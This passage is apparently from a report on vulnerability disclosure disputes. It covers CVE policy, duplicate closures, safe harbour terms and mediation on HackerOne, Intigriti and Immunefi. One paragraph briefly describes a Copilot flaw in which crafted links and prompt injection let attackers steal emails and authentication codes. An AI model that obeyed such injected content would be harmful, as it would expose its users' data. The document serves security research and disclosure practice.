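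Korman and Bargury don't appear to disagree about who was first. Korman credited Bargury even though doing so made his own discovery look less original, which is good evidence that the two findings overlap. Neither account mentions Microsoft calling Korman's report a duplicate. It is unclear whether Bargury reported the flaw to Microsoft privately or only described it in public, so heise online's claim that Microsoft had known for months rests mainly on Bargury's talk.

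Korman disagreed with Microsoft over public notice. He asked for a CVE, and Microsoft first replied that it assigns them only when customers need to act. When he pointed to the 2024 policy, Microsoft explained that it had rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", so the policy didn't apply. The second answer was consistent with the policy, as Korman accepts, but the first wasn't. This account of Microsoft's position relies on Korman's quotations and his description of the call.

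Korman argued that Microsoft should also have considered whether customers needed to assess their own risk, which the CVE Program recommends. He has the better argument, because the fix made new log entries reliable but couldn't fill the gaps in old logs, and a company investigating a former employee would want to know that a missing entry proved little. Korman had come across the flaw by accident, so there were probably gaps in the logs of companies where nobody had tried to hide anything. Microsoft hadn't broken a rule, though, since the CVE Program only recommends publication in such cases.

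A severity threshold is easy to apply, but severity measures how much damage an attacker can do, which may have little to do with what customers need to check afterwards. Microsoft did assign a CVE to a later Copilot flaw that met its threshold. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes how attackers could use crafted links to steal emails and authentication codes. The attack relied partly on prompt injection, so a flaw involving a model's behaviour can still get a CVE.

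### Permission to publish

Korman had a date from which he could publish, but a researcher whose report is a duplicate may not get one. On HackerOne, whether she does depends mainly on the vendor's disclosure setting.

| Vendor's setting | Resolved report | Report closed as a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Becomes public within 30 days of a request if nobody objects | Both sides must agree |
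| Mutual agreement | The vendor must approve | The vendor must approve |
| Disabled | May not be published | May not be published |

A vendor's own policy can add conditions. Private programmes are secret by default, and HackerOne advises people who want to publish not to join them.

HackerOne lets researchers publish as a last resort when a vendor ignores their request to do so. Suppose a vendor closes a report as a duplicate and the researcher formally asks to publish on 10 September 2026. If she follows up at least every 30 days and never gets an answer, she may publish on 9 March 2027, 180 days after her request. She may not publish this way if the vendor refuses before then, if its policy forbids publication, or if it has disabled disclosure.

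HackerOne's voluntary framework is more favourable to researchers than the binding rules. Its Baseline tier recommends a coordinated period, typically 90 days, after which vendors should respect a researcher's right to publish responsibly. A vendor that disables disclosure can still comply with the binding rules, but it would fall short of the framework.

In its May policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but tells them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw to anyone else until they have "written confirmation from us". The policy sets no deadline for this confirmation and doesn't specify what Anthropic has to confirm. If Anthropic writes back "we fixed this last week", the researcher may still not have permission to disclose the flaw.

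This makes it hard for the researcher to get the answer she needs once Anthropic regards the matter as closed, because the company may think it has already given one. HackerOne's last resort might not help her, because Anthropic could argue that its requirement for written confirmation counts as a policy prohibiting publication without it. A vendor could avoid the problem by stating in the closing message when the researcher may publish.

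### What safe harbour covers

A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against people who research its products in good faith and follow its rules. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ*, a broad statement authorising such research may also help distinguish the research from a data breach under many privacy laws. In HackerOne's standard version, the vendor also offers to help if a third party sues. The stronger "gold standard" version waives any conflicting terms of use.

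Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over research or responsible disclosure that complies with its policy. It alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, and it doesn't promise to help against lawsuits by others. A researcher who publishes without written confirmation has arguably broken the policy and may lose this protection, but that doesn't mean she has broken the law or that Anthropic would sue.

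Anthropic requires reports to be unconditional and excludes anyone who uses extortion or threats. Asking when the company found the flaw is ordinary, but a researcher who writes "Show me the ticket or I'll publish tonight" could lose her protection even if she is right about the duplicate.

A safe harbour doesn't protect a researcher's account on the platform. HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation* page for vendors lists publishing without consent among the reasons a vendor can ask HackerOne to step in.

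### Ways to appeal

| Route | Who decides | Evidence that helps | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question in the report thread | The vendor or the platform's analyst | A specific question about dates, root cause and repair | Explain the closure or reverse it |
| New technical proof | The same people | An attack that still works after the repair | Reopen the report or accept a new one |
| Platform mediation | A mediator, but usually the vendor in the end | A written rule that the vendor didn't follow | Recommend a change and sometimes pay |
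| Public disclosure | Nobody formally | Dated messages and steps that others can repeat | Put pressure on the vendor |

After a duplicate closure, the easiest option for a researcher is to ask questions in the report thread, and other staff at the vendor may not be able to help anyway. GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)* tells its support staff to send researchers back to the thread, because they can't override a decision made there. The researcher can ask when the vendor found the flaw and which version contains the fix, then test that version herself. It makes sense to ask about credit and a publication date in the same message, while somebody is still reading the thread.

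New technical proof is the strongest ground for an appeal because it doesn't depend on trust. If the researcher says the attack still works on the repaired version, the vendor can run it to check. Proof that the attack does more damage than the vendor realised is less likely to change the duplicate label, though it may earn a bonus.

Platform mediation involves somebody from outside the vendor, but it has entry conditions. HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation* requires a researcher's "signal" score, roughly her average reputation per report, to be above zero. A newcomer whose first report duplicates one closed as informative earns no points, so she can't ask for mediation. HackerOne also won't mediate reports closed more than three months ago, so a researcher who waits 180 days for permission to publish will have lost the chance to contest the closure.

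If HackerOne takes the case, it asks the vendor to try to resolve it within three business days and may then escalate it. Mediators can have HackerOne's own analysts correct a mistake, but HackerOne's *Navigating Hacker Mediations* says they work with vendors by sharing information and making recommendations. Neither document requires a vendor to show the mediator its internal ticket. HackerOne has stopped adding outside researchers to original reports, for security and privacy reasons, so a mediator can't settle an external duplicate that way. If HackerOne thinks a report was handled wrongly, it may choose to pay the researcher from its own "Make It Right" fund.

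In HackerOne's sample request for mediation, the researcher argues that her report isn't a duplicate because it targets a different endpoint and has a broader impact. Neither point is decisive under HackerOne's own same-fix test, as its example of the profile and document endpoints shows. She would do better to explain why fixing one endpoint would leave the other vulnerable. If a report is closed as a duplicate of an internal finding, the researcher can cite HackerOne's advice that vendors should be able to show they already knew about the bug, since mediators accept complaints that a decision is inconsistent with broad industry standards.

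Intigriti's mediators have more clearly defined powers. Inti explains in *Mediation and compensation process* that a mediator from outside the triage team investigates and, if the researcher is right, proposes a payment to the vendor. If the vendor doesn't make a suitable offer within 30 days, Intigriti pays the proposed amount itself, up to €100 for a low-severity flaw, €750 for a critical one and €1,000 for an exceptional one. Intigriti may suspend a vendor that has more than five such cases in a year. If the outcome is unclear, the researcher gets a €75 merchandise voucher.

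The prospect of suspension probably matters more to a vendor than the payments, since Intigriti covers those. But Intigriti won't propose a reward unless the report directly led to a code change. That could exclude many internal duplicates, because a vendor that was already repairing the flaw can say it would have made the same change anyway.

Immunefi's *Mediation* offers an expert assessment and a recommendation to both sides, but the recommendation isn't binding.

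It is hard to tell how often mediation helps. HackerOne acknowledged in an older post, *Meeting the Mediation Team at H1-702*, that it should be more open about its success rate. Its current instructions don't give a rate, though vendors can see trends in their own cases on a private dashboard. TechTarget has collected researchers' accounts of HackerOne's triage and mediation, but these may not be typical, because people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter.

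A lawsuit would be a poor way to recover most bounties. HackerOne's standards leave rewards entirely to the vendor's discretion, and Anthropic reserves "sole discretion" over whether a vulnerability exists, though it doesn't use that phrase in its rule on duplicates. Some legal systems require companies to exercise such discretion in good faith, but a researcher who sued over a $10,000 bounty could easily spend more than that on lawyers.

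Public disclosure is the only option the vendor can't block, but it usually can't be undone. Intigriti's *How to appeal a bug bounty submission* warns that publishing without permission often does more harm than good. Results also vary. Lovable shipped a fix within hours of a researcher's post, while Guan's post led to press coverage but no known advisory.

Under the CVE Program, once the flaw is public, a vendor that is a CNA can no longer prevent a CVE by refusing to assign one or by not answering. The researcher can take the refusal to the organisation that oversees the vendor, which must then decide for itself whether the flaw is a vulnerability. She may get a public record of the flaw, perhaps with her name on it, even if the vendor still considers her report a duplicate.
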